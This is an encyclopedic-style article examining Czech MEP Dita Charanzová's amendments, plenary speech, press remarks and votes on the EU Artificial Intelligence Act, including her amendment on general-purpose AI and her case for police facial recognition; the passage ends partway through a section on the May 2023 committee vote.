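# Dita Charanzová's statements and votes on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act

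## The AI Act and Charanzová's role in the European Parliament

Dita Charanzová is a Czech politician and former diplomat who sat in the European Parliament from July 2014 to July 2024, the last five years as one of its vice-presidents. During her second term, Parliament negotiated and passed the Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Her documented part in that work is small. She signed 25 amendments in June 2022, abstained when the committees in charge voted on the draft on 11 May 2023, and spoke in the plenary debate of 13 June 2023, the day before the full Parliament adopted its position.

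### Her offices

Charanzová came to politics from the Czech diplomatic service, where she had worked on EU affairs and chaired the Council's Trade Policy Committee during the Czech presidency of 2009. She won her seat in 2014 from third place on the list of ANO 2011, the party of the Czech businessman Andrej Babiš, and headed the list in 2019. She ran as an independent both times. In June 2023, the month of the plenary debate on the AI Act, she announced that she would not run for ANO again because she disagreed with its conservative and nationalist direction. The views of ANO's leaders in Prague on regulating AI are therefore a poor guide to hers.

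Charanzová sat in Parliament with the liberal group, which took the name Renew Europe in 2019. Parliament elected her one of its fourteen vice-presidents that July and re-elected her in January 2022. Vice-presidents chair sittings and divide administrative duties, but the office gives them no authority over the content of a bill. Charanzová's duties included cybersecurity and relations with national parliaments.

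Charanzová was also Renew Europe's coordinator for the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), according to the speakers' list of the Council of Europe's *World Forum for Democracy 2023*. A coordinator runs a political group's work in one committee, bargaining with the other groups' coordinators over who gets which file and organising colleagues before votes. IMCO handles much of the EU's digital and product law. Charanzová had a significant part in the talks on the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms, and the General Product Safety Regulation.

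The AI Act belonged to the same field. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) call the final law a hybrid, made up mostly of provisions on product safety, standards and consumer protection, with some rules on fundamental rights added. A member with Charanzová's background might well have sought a leading role on it.

### Who led the work on the AI Act

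Charanzová held no formal role on the AI Act. Parliament gives each bill to a rapporteur, who drafts its position and leads its negotiators, and the political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the bill and negotiate the text. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a briefing from Parliament's research service last updated in September 2024, lists everyone who held either post, and Charanzová is not among them. Because IMCO shared the bill with the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), there were two rapporteurs: Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for IMCO, and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew Europe, for LIBE. The twelve shadow rapporteurs came from seven groups and included Svenja Hahn, a German liberal, for Renew and Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of the Left. Charanzová was not a rapporteur for an associated committee either.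 *Artificial Intelligence Act* (European Parliament, 2023), a summary of the file from October of that year, lists those rapporteurs as Eva Maydell, Axel Voss and Marcel Kolaja.

Parltrack, a free database that compiles Parliament's own records, is consistent with this. Its page for Charanzová under the bill's file number, *Activities of Dita CHARANZOVÁ related to 2021/0106(COD)*, lists the 25 amendments and one speech, but no report or shadow report. The corresponding page for her colleague, *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, lists a shadow report and 363 amendments. Amendments 311 and 348 are listed under both names, so at least part of Charanzová's list was joint work with Hahn, the group's negotiator.

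When the committees approved the draft in May 2023, Renew Europe's press statement, *AI Act* (2023), quoted Tudorache and Hahn but did not mention Charanzová. Hahn saw "a clear liberal handwriting" in the text and called it a liberal win. The group's coordinator in IMCO had abstained on the draft, which is reason enough not to treat Renew's position as Charanzová's.

She may have influenced the file as coordinator, through the allocation of posts or talks among Renew's members. Lists of rapporteurs and amendments would not show such work, and crediting her with any would be a guess.

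### How the Act sorts AI by risk

The Commission's draft set duties according to how dangerous a use of AI is, which EU officials call the risk-based approach. The final law keeps this approach, with four levels of risk.

The Act bans uses of AI in the highest risk tier. The standard example in 2021 was social scoring by governments, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour or personal traits and treats them better or worse accordingly. The European Commission's *AI Act* now lists nine banned practices. Eight date from the original law, and amendments in 2026 added the ninth, which covers AI "nudification" apps and similar tools.

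Most of the Act's detailed rules concern the next class, high-risk systems. A firm may sell such a system only if the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it serves as a safety component in a product that EU safety law already covers, as AI does in robot-assisted surgery, or because an annex to the Act lists its use. The annex lists recruitment, for example, which covers software that sorts job applicants' CVs. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the person or firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

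Below that level, limited-risk systems, such as those that produce deepfakes, have only transparency duties, so that people know they are looking at artificial content. Minimal-risk systems have no special duties. The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, an online history of the bill, gives spam filters as the example.

Lawmakers had particular trouble agreeing on the risk level of remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily data with a database, without knowing beforehand whether the person sought will be there. "Real-time" systems do this as the camera films or with no significant delay, as when police run live facial recognition in a railway station. "Post" systems are used to search the footage later. The Commission proposed restricting police use of real-time identification in public places. In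 2023 Parliament went further, seeking to ban real-time use outright and to allow later searches only in cases of severe crime and with a judge's prior authorisation.

### Why general-purpose AI did not fit

To place a system on one of these levels, a regulator has to know what the system is for. General-purpose AI can serve many purposes, and its developer did not build it for any one of them. During the negotiations, the Brussels think tank Bruegel wrote in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023) that the draft followed the tradition of EU product liability law, in which a product has a single, well-defined purpose.

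The argument over general-purpose AI was largely about how to divide duties between a model's original developer and whoever adapts it. An employer can use a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to rank job applicants, which is a high-risk use. A shop can use the same model to write product descriptions, and hardly any duties apply. The developer may not know about either use. Classifying the model as high-risk because of what the employer might do would also burden every harmless use. But if the duties depend only on the final use, they may fall on an employer or a small software firm that cannot inspect the model's training data or repair its faults.

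The bill's terminology changed during the legislative process. The amendments of June 2022 use the term "general purpose AI systems", with examples that include speech recognition and translation. Parliament's text of 2023 added "foundation model", for a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. As Gstrein and colleagues point out, the final Act dropped that term. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" that other firms can build into their own products, and a general-purpose AI system as an application based on such a model, as ChatGPT is based on GPT.

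OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made general-purpose AI a public issue, on 30 November 2022. Charanzová's amendments, including any on general-purpose AI, are dated more than five months earlier.

### From proposal to law

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure, Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, each adopt a position on the Commission's text and then negotiate a common version. In Parliament, members of the IMCO and LIBE committees tabled their amendments in June 2022; those Charanzová signed are dated 13 June.

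The Council adopted its position first, in December 2022. It narrowed the definition of AI, excluded military and national security uses, and added provisions on general-purpose systems. The two parliamentary committees voted on 11 May 2023, and their report to the plenary, European Parliament (2023), is dated 22 May. The full Parliament debated the bill on 13 June and adopted its negotiating position the next day. The adopted text had a longer list of bans than the one members had set out to amend a year earlier. It also added a requirement that a system pose a "significant risk" before the high-risk rules apply, duties for the providers of foundation models, and a new EU body, the AI Office.

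Negotiators from Parliament, the Council and the Commission met from June to December 2023. General-purpose AI was among the most controversial subjects, and several governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, resisted parts of Parliament's approach. The negotiators reached a deal after a final session of about 36 hours, on 9 December according to Parliament's history or 8 December according to Gstrein and colleagues. The compromise kept the risk levels for particular uses and added separate rules for general-purpose models, with stricter rules for the most capable.

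Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August. Charanzová's term in Parliament ended in mid-July, after the Act was published but before it entered into force, when the newly elected members took their seats.

An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, revised October 2026) dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, while Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) puts Parliament's adoption in June. Charanzová had left Parliament nearly two years before either date, and her votes and amendments concern only the original Act.

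### Amendments, speeches and votes as evidence

The evidence of Charanzová's views on the Act consists of the amendments she signed, her statements in Parliament and to the Czech press, and her votes.

Amendments are the most exact source because they give the wording that a member was prepared to see in the law, sometimes changing only a single word. But members often sign together, and an adviser or the group's negotiator may have written the text. A signature is therefore good evidence of support, but weak evidence of who wrote the amendment or how much the point mattered to the member. A member can also sign amendments that don't form one consistent position. Amendments 428 and 430, both under Charanzová's name, rewrite the same recital (a numbered paragraph in the preamble, which explains the law's articles but creates no duties by itself) in different ways.

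Speeches are better evidence of priorities, since the speaker picks the subject and the emphasis. They are worse evidence on detail, because a member usually has only a minute or two in a plenary debate, so her silence about some part of a long law means almost nothing. An interview leaves more room for reasons, but the journalist chooses the questions and an editor decides what to print.

A vote has direct consequences, and in a roll-call vote Parliament records each member's choice by name. But when voting on an entire text, a member can only vote for it, vote against it or abstain, and the record gives no reason. Her group may have pressed her to follow its line. Abstentions are especially hard to interpret, because a member may abstain whether she finds a bill too strict or too weak.

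Charanzová's positions are hard to compare across dates because they concern different versions of the Act. Her amendments of June 2022 respond to the Commission's draft. Her abstention of May 2023 concerns the committees' rewritten version, which added duties for foundation models and widened the bans. The vote of March 2024 was on the compromise with the governments. If she supported something in 2022 and held back in 2023, the reason may be a change in her views or the change in the text.

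## The amendments she signed in June 2022

Members of the two committees tabled more than 3,300 amendments to the Commission's draft, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022). Charanzová signed 25 of them. Only four (802, 1208, 1614 and 2139) concern the binding articles. Of the rest, 20 change or add recitals and one adds a line to the list of documents that opens the preamble. These 21 could only have influenced how courts and regulators read the Act.

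Charanzová's Parltrack page lists no co-signers, but at least 21 of her 25 amendments also appear in Parltrack's *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* or *123 Amendments of Malik AZMANI related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Azmani is a Dutch liberal who also sat with Renew Europe. Members of the group did not all sign the same amendments. Of Charanzová's amendments, Hahn signed eight that Tudorache did not, including the one on general-purpose AI, and Tudorache and Azmani signed three that Hahn did not.

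Some of this wording is also in the final Act, but her amendments may not be the reason, because several members tabled the same ideas and the governments negotiated their own text.

Parltrack also runs deleted and new words together, as in "softwareAI systems", so readers have to compare each amendment with the Commission's draft to see what changed. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) shows that draft next to the later positions of Parliament and the Council.

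### Amendment 404 on general-purpose AI

The joint draft report by Tudorache and Benifei contained no amendments on general-purpose AI, as Open Future, a European think tank on digital policy, noted. Amendment 404, which Charanzová signed with Hahn, addressed that gap with a new recital. It divides the duties as follows:

1. A general-purpose system has no "intended purpose" in the Act's sense until someone adapts it to a use that the Act covers. Since the high-risk list works by intended purpose, the unadapted system is not high-risk.
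2. The original developer has to meet only Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
3. Whoever adapts the system to a specific regulated use and puts it on the market or into service becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties.
4. The original developer gives this new provider the "essential, relevant and reasonably expected information" needed to comply, but does not have to compromise its intellectual property or trade secrets.

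Hahn had already tabled a less demanding version of amendment 404 in the Legal Affairs Committee in March 2022. It would have made the original developer answerable only for the accuracy of the information it passed on. Hahn's version was an article, however, while amendment 404 is a recital. Article 15 of the Commission's draft applied only to high-risk systems. A recital could not have extended it to others, and Charanzová's list contains no article that would have done so.

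### A CV-screening tool under three texts

Suppose a start-up with ten employees pays for access to a large language model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants. Under all three texts below, recruitment is a high-risk use, and the start-up is the tool's provider and has the full set of high-risk duties. The texts differ in what the model's developer has to do.

| Text | Developer's own duties | Help for the start-up |
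|---|---|---|
| Amendment 404 (June 2022) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Necessary information, except trade secrets |
| Parliament's position (June 2023) | Reduce foreseeable risks, check training data, test and document the model, manage quality, register the model | Documentation, technical access and other assistance; protection from unfair contract terms |
| Final Act (2024) | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risks | Documentation of the model's abilities and limits, except trade secrets; a written agreement on information and technical access |

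If the tool ranked women lower for engineering jobs because of patterns in the model's training data, amendment 404 would have made the start-up responsible for dealing with the biased data, although it had never seen that data. The start-up could have asked the developer for information, but the developer could have withheld whatever it considered a trade secret. Parliament's 2023 text gave the developer its own duty to look for bias in the data.

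The final Act is closer to amendment 404 for ordinary models. It places no general duty on their developers to remove such bias, but requires them to describe the data and the model's limitations to firms that build on the model. Parliament had also been stricter about open-source models. The committees' report gave open-source foundation models the same obligations as any others, as Open Future pointed out, whereas the final Act exempts most open-source models from the documentation duties.

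### Would the split have hurt small firms?

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* sets out the case against placing the burden on firms like this start-up. The alliance represents a network of 45,000 small and medium-sized technology firms. It was opposing attempts by large technology companies to take general-purpose AI out of the Act altogether. Amendment 404 would not have done that, but much of the alliance's argument also applies to it.

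Part of that argument is that making a model comply with the rules once, before anyone sells access to it, costs less than having every customer try to do so afterwards. A handful of companies can afford to train the most advanced models, while hundreds of smaller ones may build products on them.

The alliance also argued that a small firm could not fulfil some duties, because it has no access to the training data and cannot write complete technical documentation for someone else's model, make that model accurate or guarantee that the developer managed risks and quality properly. Amendment 404 partly meets this objection by leaving accuracy and robustness with the developer and requiring the developer to share information. It does not address the training data or the developer's risk management.

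One argument for Amendment 404 is that many risks depend on how a model is used. Whether the CV tool treats applicants fairly depends partly on the instructions the start-up writes, the score at which it rejects people and whether a recruiter checks the results. If a developer, which may itself be a small firm, had to meet every high-risk requirement for every possible use, it might forbid customers to use its model in recruitment, and the start-up would then have no product.

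This is a good reason to make the start-up responsible for how its tool works in recruitment, but not for training data that only the developer can examine. The alliance had the better case on training data. Amendment 404 also fits awkwardly with the rest of Charanzová's amendments, in which she repeatedly seeks lighter burdens for small firms.

The EU returned to this problem in a 2026 amending law, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full. The law specifies the help that a system's original provider must give a firm that turns the system into a high-risk one, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It also adds AI models to the supplies that a written agreement must cover, and lets authorities fine companies that breach either duty. But a provider can still avoid the duty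 to cooperate by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### Narrower duties and wider protection

Several amendments would have reduced the number of high-risk systems. Amendment 563 would have limited the employment category to AI that makes decisions or materially influences them. Software that ranks applicants would have remained high-risk, but a program that only schedules interviews would not. The final Act applies a similar test to nearly the whole high-risk list. It exempts systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they do not materially influence a decision, but never those that profile people. A tool that evaluates applicants from their personal data would usually be profiling them.

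Amendments 375 and 546 concern identity verification, such as unlocking a phone with one's face. Amendment 375 excludes verification from the definition of remote biometric identification if the person has consented beforehand. Amendment 546 removes it from the high-risk class without mentioning consent. Hahn and Tudorache also signed amendment 374, a variant of 375 without the consent condition, but Charanzová did not. The final Act excludes verification without requiring consent.

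Neither amendment would have changed the rules for live facial recognition by the police, which she spoke about later. Hahn and Tudorache signed amendments to ban that practice outright, and another to ban AI that predicts whether a person will offend. Charanzová signed none of these, but she did not necessarily oppose them.

Amendment 613 states that the requirements for high-risk systems should not add "undue regulatory burdens or costs". Hahn, Tudorache and Azmani also signed it. Parliament's 2023 text has almost the same sentence, but the final Act instead calls for proportionate and effective measures.

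Amendment 534 deals with AI in products such as lifts, toys and radio equipment. The Commission wanted to treat such AI as high-risk whenever the product needs an outside body's approval under EU product law. The amendment would have limited this to products that need approval for safety reasons. The final Act did not include that limit, but the 2026 law introduced it. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, AI in a product no longer counts as high-risk under this rule if the product needs outside approval solely for other reasons, such as radio interference.

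Two amendments go the other way. Amendment 554 adds the internet to the list of essential supplies, such as water and electricity, whose AI safety components are high-risk. The final Act's list includes a similar category, "critical digital infrastructure".

Amendment 515 contains the most far-reaching protection among the amendments Charanzová signed. It defends end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and recipient read a message, and opposes "any kind of general or targeted surveillance" of private content by public or private bodies. It says the Act should therefore prohibit AI that violates privacy in online communication services. The final Act contains no such ban, and its preamble mentions encryption only as one way for providers to protect personal data.

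### Two versions of the ban on manipulation

Amendments 428 and 430 rewrite recital 16, which explains the ban on manipulative AI. The Commission's version covered systems intended to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Such systems might use signals people cannot consciously perceive, or exploit the weaknesses of children and of people with reduced capacities.

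Amendment 428, which Tudorache and Azmani also signed, keeps the requirement of intention but broadens the text in almost every other respect. It adds "purposefully manipulative techniques", extends protection to any vulnerable group, and includes harm to a person's rights or to the values of the Union.

Amendment 430, which Hahn also signed, covers systems with "the objective to or the effect of" distorting behaviour. It protects groups defined by age, disability, or social or economic situation. Suppose a betting app's software learns to send offers to people in debt late at night, although nobody at the company planned this. Under 428 the app would probably fall outside the ban because nobody intended this, but under 430 the effect could be enough. The text in Parltrack still contains an older sentence that requires intention. Parltrack does not mark deletions, so it is unclear whether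 the signatories meant to keep that sentence.

The final ban covers purposefully manipulative techniques, as in amendment 428, and applies to a system's objective or effect, as in amendment 430. It also protects people who are vulnerable because of their social or economic situation, but it applies only where harm is significant and leaves out harm to the Union's values. By signing both amendments, Charanzová supported a broader ban than the Commission's, but her signatures do not show whether she thought intention should matter.

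### Scope, transparency and consultation

Amendment 399 excludes AI built solely for scientific research, as does the final Act. Amendment 358 calls for a definition of AI in line with international ones, and for the Commission to consult bodies such as the OECD. The final Act's preamble also calls for international alignment.

The Commission had exempted foreign authorities that use AI under police and judicial cooperation agreements with the EU. Amendment 393 restricts the exemption to "trusted countries" and organisations that share the Union's values. The final Act instead applies it only if the foreign partner provides adequate safeguards for fundamental rights.

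Amendment 713 requires people who publish deepfakes to label them clearly and visibly. It also exempts content in obviously artistic or fictional films from the duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. The final Act sets lighter rules for deepfakes in creative works than for other deepfakes, but still requires some disclosure.

Amendment 599 would change the description of high-risk AI in the courts to cover systems that help a judge research either the facts or the law in order to decide a particular case. The final Act kept the Commission's wording, which refers to facts and law together. Amendment 773 calls for the Commission to consult industry and civil society before it updates the Act's technical annexes.

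The remaining changes are minor. Amendment 1614 appears to add the word "relevant" to a rule on the risks that remain after a provider has taken precautions, and the final Act includes that word. Amendment 1208 replaces "which" with "that" in the ban on social scoring. Amendment 311 adds a reference to the European Central Bank's opinion on the draft.

### Help for small firms

Six amendments concern small firms or the conditions for innovation. Amendments 348, to a recital, and 802, to Article 1, add support for innovation, "with a particular focus on SMEs and start-ups", to the Act's stated aims. Amendment 802 also mentions reducing regulatory burdens. Azmani's amendment 805 is nearly identical to 802. Article 1 of the final Act lists measures to support innovation with the same focus, but does not mention reducing burdens.

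Amendment 733 replaces the Commission's term "small-scale" providers with start-ups and SMEs in a recital on awareness-raising and the fees for checking high-risk systems. "Small-scale" covered only micro and small enterprises, which have fewer than 50 employees, while an SME can have up to 249. The final Act requires lower fees for SMEs.

The same change has a larger effect in amendment 576, on credit scoring. The Commission's draft treated AI that assesses creditworthiness as high-risk but exempted small-scale providers that put it into service for their own use. The amendment extends the exemption to all SMEs and start-ups, so a lender with 200 employees would have been exempt from the high-risk rules.

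The recital justifies the exemption by the "very limited scale of the impact", which is less convincing for a firm of that size. The lender's size makes no difference to an applicant whom a biased system turns down. The final Act contains no exemption for small lenders.

Amendment 720 concerns regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test new AI systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. In its recital, the Commission encouraged national authorities to set up sandboxes, and the amendment adds that governments should give them enough money and staff. The final Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox and to provide sufficient resources.

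Amendment 2139 requires the Commission to consult industry, start-ups and SMEs when it writes common specifications, the technical rules that can be used where standards are missing. Under the final Act, the Commission consults an advisory forum that includes all three.

### The 2026 amending law

The amending law is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. In the official copy from the Council of the EU (2026), the preamble gives "certain implementation challenges" as the reason for the changes.

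The 2026 law extends much of the Act's relief for SMEs to small mid-caps, companies that have outgrown the SME category but have fewer than 750 employees. They too may now submit simplified technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. All SMEs without partner or linked companies may now use a simplified quality management system, which the original Act allowed only for microenterprises, with fewer than ten employees. The law also gives governments an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to open their sandboxes, and allows the EU's AI Office to run one with priority access for smaller firms.

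The amending law that postponed the high-risk rules took effect six days before the rules for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, were due to start applying on 2 August 2026. It postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year.

The delay could exempt the start-up's CV tool from the high-risk rules. They will not apply if the start-up puts the tool on the market before the new date, 2 December 2027, sells it only to private employers and does not significantly change its design afterwards.

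## Her speech of June 2023 and her remarks to the Czech press

Charanzová spoke in English in the plenary debate on the AI Act in Strasbourg on 13 June 2023. Her speech was under 200 words. She spoke as an individual member, since Hahn had already spoken for the Renew group. The transcript is the European Parliament's *Législation sur l’intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023).

### The argument of the speech

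Charanzová began by saying that AI would help to cure cancer and solve problems more quickly, and that it could help to fight crime such as terrorism. She saw it as a chance and not a risk. She said that people could misuse it, but that it was "just a tool". She argued that hitting your finger with a hammer is no reason to ban hammers and stop building houses, or to stop developing better and safer tools. She agreed that people needed "guidelines" for using AI wisely, but she thought that a ban on innovation would go much too far. Nobody, she said, would have developed electricity, cars or aeroplanes without taking a risk. She closed by saying that she wanted AI to develop in Europe.

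Charanzová did not say who wanted to ban innovation, and no speaker in the debate proposed a ban on AI. Francesca Donato, an Italian member, mentioned that more than 1,000 experts and business figures, including Elon Musk, had called for a moratorium. However, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, had already told members that the Act was not a pause.

Charanzová may instead have meant the list of banned uses in the committees' text, especially live facial recognition in public places. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) wanted to let the police use it in certain cases. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish EPP member who spoke just before Charanzová, urged colleagues to allow it against terrorist attacks and kidnappings. Charanzová's remark about terrorism fits that dispute, although she did not mention facial recognition in the speech.

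"Guidelines" is also an odd word for a binding law that lets authorities fine companies. She probably did not want a voluntary code, since she supported rules for developers in her remarks to the Czech press at the time of the vote.

### Does the hammer comparison work?

The comparison is a good argument for regulating the uses of a technology instead of banning it, but the Act mostly does this already. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, praised its "focus on the use of technology" in the same debate. According to the European Commission's *Umělá inteligence* (2023), a set of questions and answers in Czech, most AI systems pose little or no risk.

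Even the bans in Parliament's text applied to particular uses. The text would have banned emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, but not for medical or research purposes, the Czech news outlet CNN Prima News reported. A company could therefore have sold a hospital software that reads facial expressions, but could not have sold it to an employer who wanted to watch staff.

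A ban on one use can still hold back innovation. A company might never develop emotion recognition software if employers would have been its main customers. Whether the ban is worth that loss depends on how the software affects the people it is used on, and calling AI a tool does not answer that question.

In Charanzová's example, the person holding the hammer is also the one who gets hurt. The Act mostly deals with harm to people other than the user, such as a job applicant whom software ranks too low or a passer-by whom a camera misidentifies as a suspect. These people did not choose the tool and may not know that anyone is using it.

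Unlike a hammer, most modern AI systems are not fully predictable. Developers train them on examples instead of writing out every rule, so they cannot foresee how a system will respond to every new situation. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Social Democrat, described a Pentagon project in which software designed to detect people missed all eight soldiers who tried to fool it. Some turned somersaults for 300 metres, others used cardboard boxes, and one looked like a tree. The training data had no examples of people behaving like that. Vitanov concluded that a flawed technology is flawed "no matter who uses it".

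Elżbieta Kruk, a Polish conservative who spoke directly after Charanzová, warned of systems that not even their makers can fully control. Rules for users are not enough for such systems, because even a careful user cannot prevent a fault the developer missed. Charanzová's phrase "better and safer tools" is compatible with duties on developers, but she did not say what those duties should be.

Her other examples (electricity, cars and aeroplanes) are closer to AI because they can kill bystanders. Their makers now have to meet detailed safety requirements, although engineers took risks with all three before anyone knew how to write good safety rules, and strict rules at the start might have delayed them.

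Alexandra Geese, a German Green, argued for regulation by comparing AI with aviation. She cited a 2022 survey in which, by her account, half of AI researchers saw a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction. Few people would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing, she said, and aviation has rules so that people can fly safely. Charanzová's examples are a good argument against stopping AI until it is free of risk, but they do little to show that the committees' text was too strict.

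### Hahn, Kolaja and Konečná in the same debate

Hahn also argued that the opportunities and risks of AI always lie in how people use it, but she applied this to facial recognition and supported a ban. She said the technology was very practical for unlocking a phone, but that surveillance of public places was something Europeans knew from China and had no place in the EU. Two other members of Renew Europe, Karen Melchior and Barry Andrews, also spoke against biometric mass surveillance.

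Hahn was also more specific than Charanzová about general-purpose AI. She defended the decision to set quality standards for systems such as ChatGPT instead of banning them or classing them as high-risk. She wanted companies to test new systems in regulatory sandboxes and warned against both over-regulation and surveillance. In their speeches, both women wanted more innovation in Europe, but Charanzová did not say whether she agreed with Hahn's way of regulating general-purpose AI.

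Marcel Kolaja, a Czech Pirate, called for a ban on facial recognition in public spaces. He asked members whether they would want the worst politician in their own country to control a system that records where people walk and whom they talk to. His argument holds even if the present government and police do nothing wrong, because once the cameras and software are in place, a later government can use them to look for different people.

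This is a serious reply to the idea that AI is just a tool, because a state cannot choose who will operate a surveillance system in ten years, even if it trusts the people who operate it today. Kolaja also supported classifying software that monitors students during exams as high-risk.

Kateřina Konečná, speaking for the Left group, thought the text was too weak. In her view, AI that determines access to education, assesses job applicants or decides on dismissals is always high-risk, but the committees' text would not automatically classify it that way. She also objected that employers could use AI to monitor staff without their consent, which she called a "corporate dystopia". She said she could not support the bill unless Parliament adopted the amendments she and her colleague Cornelia Ernst had tabled.

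Charanzová did not mention employment in her speech, but a year earlier she had signed an amendment to narrow the high-risk category that covers it. Konečná's approach would give job applicants more certainty, because the maker of a CV-ranking tool could not avoid the rules by arguing that its product posed no significant risk. It would also impose the full duties on tools that have little effect on the final decision.

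### Her case for facial recognition

CNN Prima News quoted Charanzová in its report on Parliament's vote of 14 June 2023. The report described live facial recognition as probably the biggest dispute over the bill, and said that some members, including the Czech Pirates, feared that authoritarian regimes would abuse AI. Charanzová said in Strasbourg that privacy and security were in conflict on this issue, and that facial recognition was needed in cases such as child abductions or the threat of terrorist attacks.

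The EPP's amendment covered both purposes and the search for serious criminals. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, gave the main reason for it in the plenary debate, saying that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours of disappearing. If the police have a photograph of a missing child, a live system could alert them as the child passes a railway station camera, while a search of the recordings the next day might come too late.

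But the system has to scan the face of everyone who passes to find that child, and the authorities have to install it before the abduction happens. Patrick Breyer of the German Pirate Party argued that thousands of people are always wanted under court orders, so the exceptions could justify constant surveillance. He also said biometric mass surveillance had not found a single terrorist, and that up to 99% of the people it flagged were innocent.

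Such a figure is possible even with fairly accurate software. Suppose 100,000 people pass through a station in a day and one of them is wanted. If the system recognises that person but also wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it produces about 100 false alarms for one correct alert, so about 99% of its alerts are wrong. The police might accept that many checks to save a child's life, but the checks would be much harder to justify as a daily routine.

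Charanzová acknowledged the conflict with privacy and gave good reasons for an exception, but in the quoted remarks she did not answer the Pirates' fear that a government could later use the same system for other purposes. Legal limits could reduce that danger. In the plenary debate, Pilar del Castillo Vera, a Spanish EPP member, wanted a court to authorise each use and the law to limit its duration. CNN Prima News does not report whether Charanzová wanted similar safeguards.

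### Developers' responsibility and consumers' trust

Charanzová also told Czech journalists that the rules set boundaries for AI and give developers a clear instruction to "feel responsible for what they create". She said the rules were also meant to increase consumers' trust in AI systems. These remarks are more favourable to regulation than her speech of 13 June, in which she mentioned rules only briefly and did not discuss developers' duties.

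Her remarks to the press also qualify her claim that AI is just a tool, since a hammer's maker would have nothing to feel responsible for if only the user were responsible for what happens. A more reasonable view is that the maker is responsible if the hammer's head flies off, and the user is responsible for where it strikes. Amendment 404 divided the duties for general-purpose AI in a similar way, though it left most of them to the firm that adapts the system. The "developers" in her remarks could mean that firm, the maker of the original model or both.

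### Subjects she did not address, and other debates

Neither the speech nor the CNN Prima News report gives Charanzová's view of ChatGPT, foundation models or what the Act would cost small firms. The report describes the new rules for programs like ChatGPT but does not quote her on them. In the plenary debate, Tudorache defended the rules for foundation models, and Axel Voss, a German EPP member, wanted more exemptions for small firms and start-ups. Charanzová had signed amendments on small firms and general-purpose AI a year earlier.

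She may have returned to these subjects elsewhere. Parltrack's *491 Plenary speeches of Dita CHARANZOVÁ* contains entries under her name for several related debates:

- automated decision-making and consumer protection, on 10 February 2020
- the Digital Services Act together with reports on AI ethics, liability and intellectual property, on 19 October 2020
- generative AI, on 13 July 2023
- a package of measures to help small firms, on 13 September 2023

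The list gives only titles and dates, and it includes remarks she made while chairing sittings. The entry on generative AI, for example, comes just before entries for "Resumption of the sitting" and "Voting time", which suggests that she was chairing that day. She may have only opened or closed the debate.

Parltrack's page for the AI Act lists only one speech by her on the bill, given on 13 June 2023. But its full list of her speeches has a second entry called "Artificial Intelligence Act (debate)", dated 12 March 2024 and without the bill's file number. The European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings* (2024) confirms that members debated the Act on that date, a day before they approved the final text.

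## How she voted in committee and in plenary

Charanzová abstained on the AI Act in committee in May 2023 and voted for the final law in March 2024. Members also voted on it in June 2023 and February 2024, but her votes on those two dates are unconfirmed.

| Date | Who voted, and on what | For | Against | Abstained | Charanzová |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May 2023 | IMCO and LIBE, on their rewritten text | 83 | 7 | 12 | Abstained |
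| 14 June 2023 | Full Parliament, on its negotiating position | 499 | 28 | 93 | Unconfirmed |
| 13 February 2024 | IMCO and LIBE, on the deal with the governments | 71 | 8 | 7 | Unconfirmed |
| 13 March 2024 | Full Parliament, on the same deal | 523 | 46 | 49 | For |

Each decision needed a majority of the votes cast, which in Parliament excludes abstentions. None of the four results was close, and the text would have passed each time even if everyone who abstained had voted no. A member could therefore object by abstaining or voting no without much risk of defeating the law.

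### The committee vote of May 2023

On 11 May, a yes vote supported sending the committees' text to the full Parliament as their recommended position, a no vote opposed sending it, and an abstention did neither. CYBERSEC Forum's *European Parliament’s Leading Committees give green-light to the AI Act* (2023) reported 84 votes in favour, but the official record, the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023), lists 83 names.

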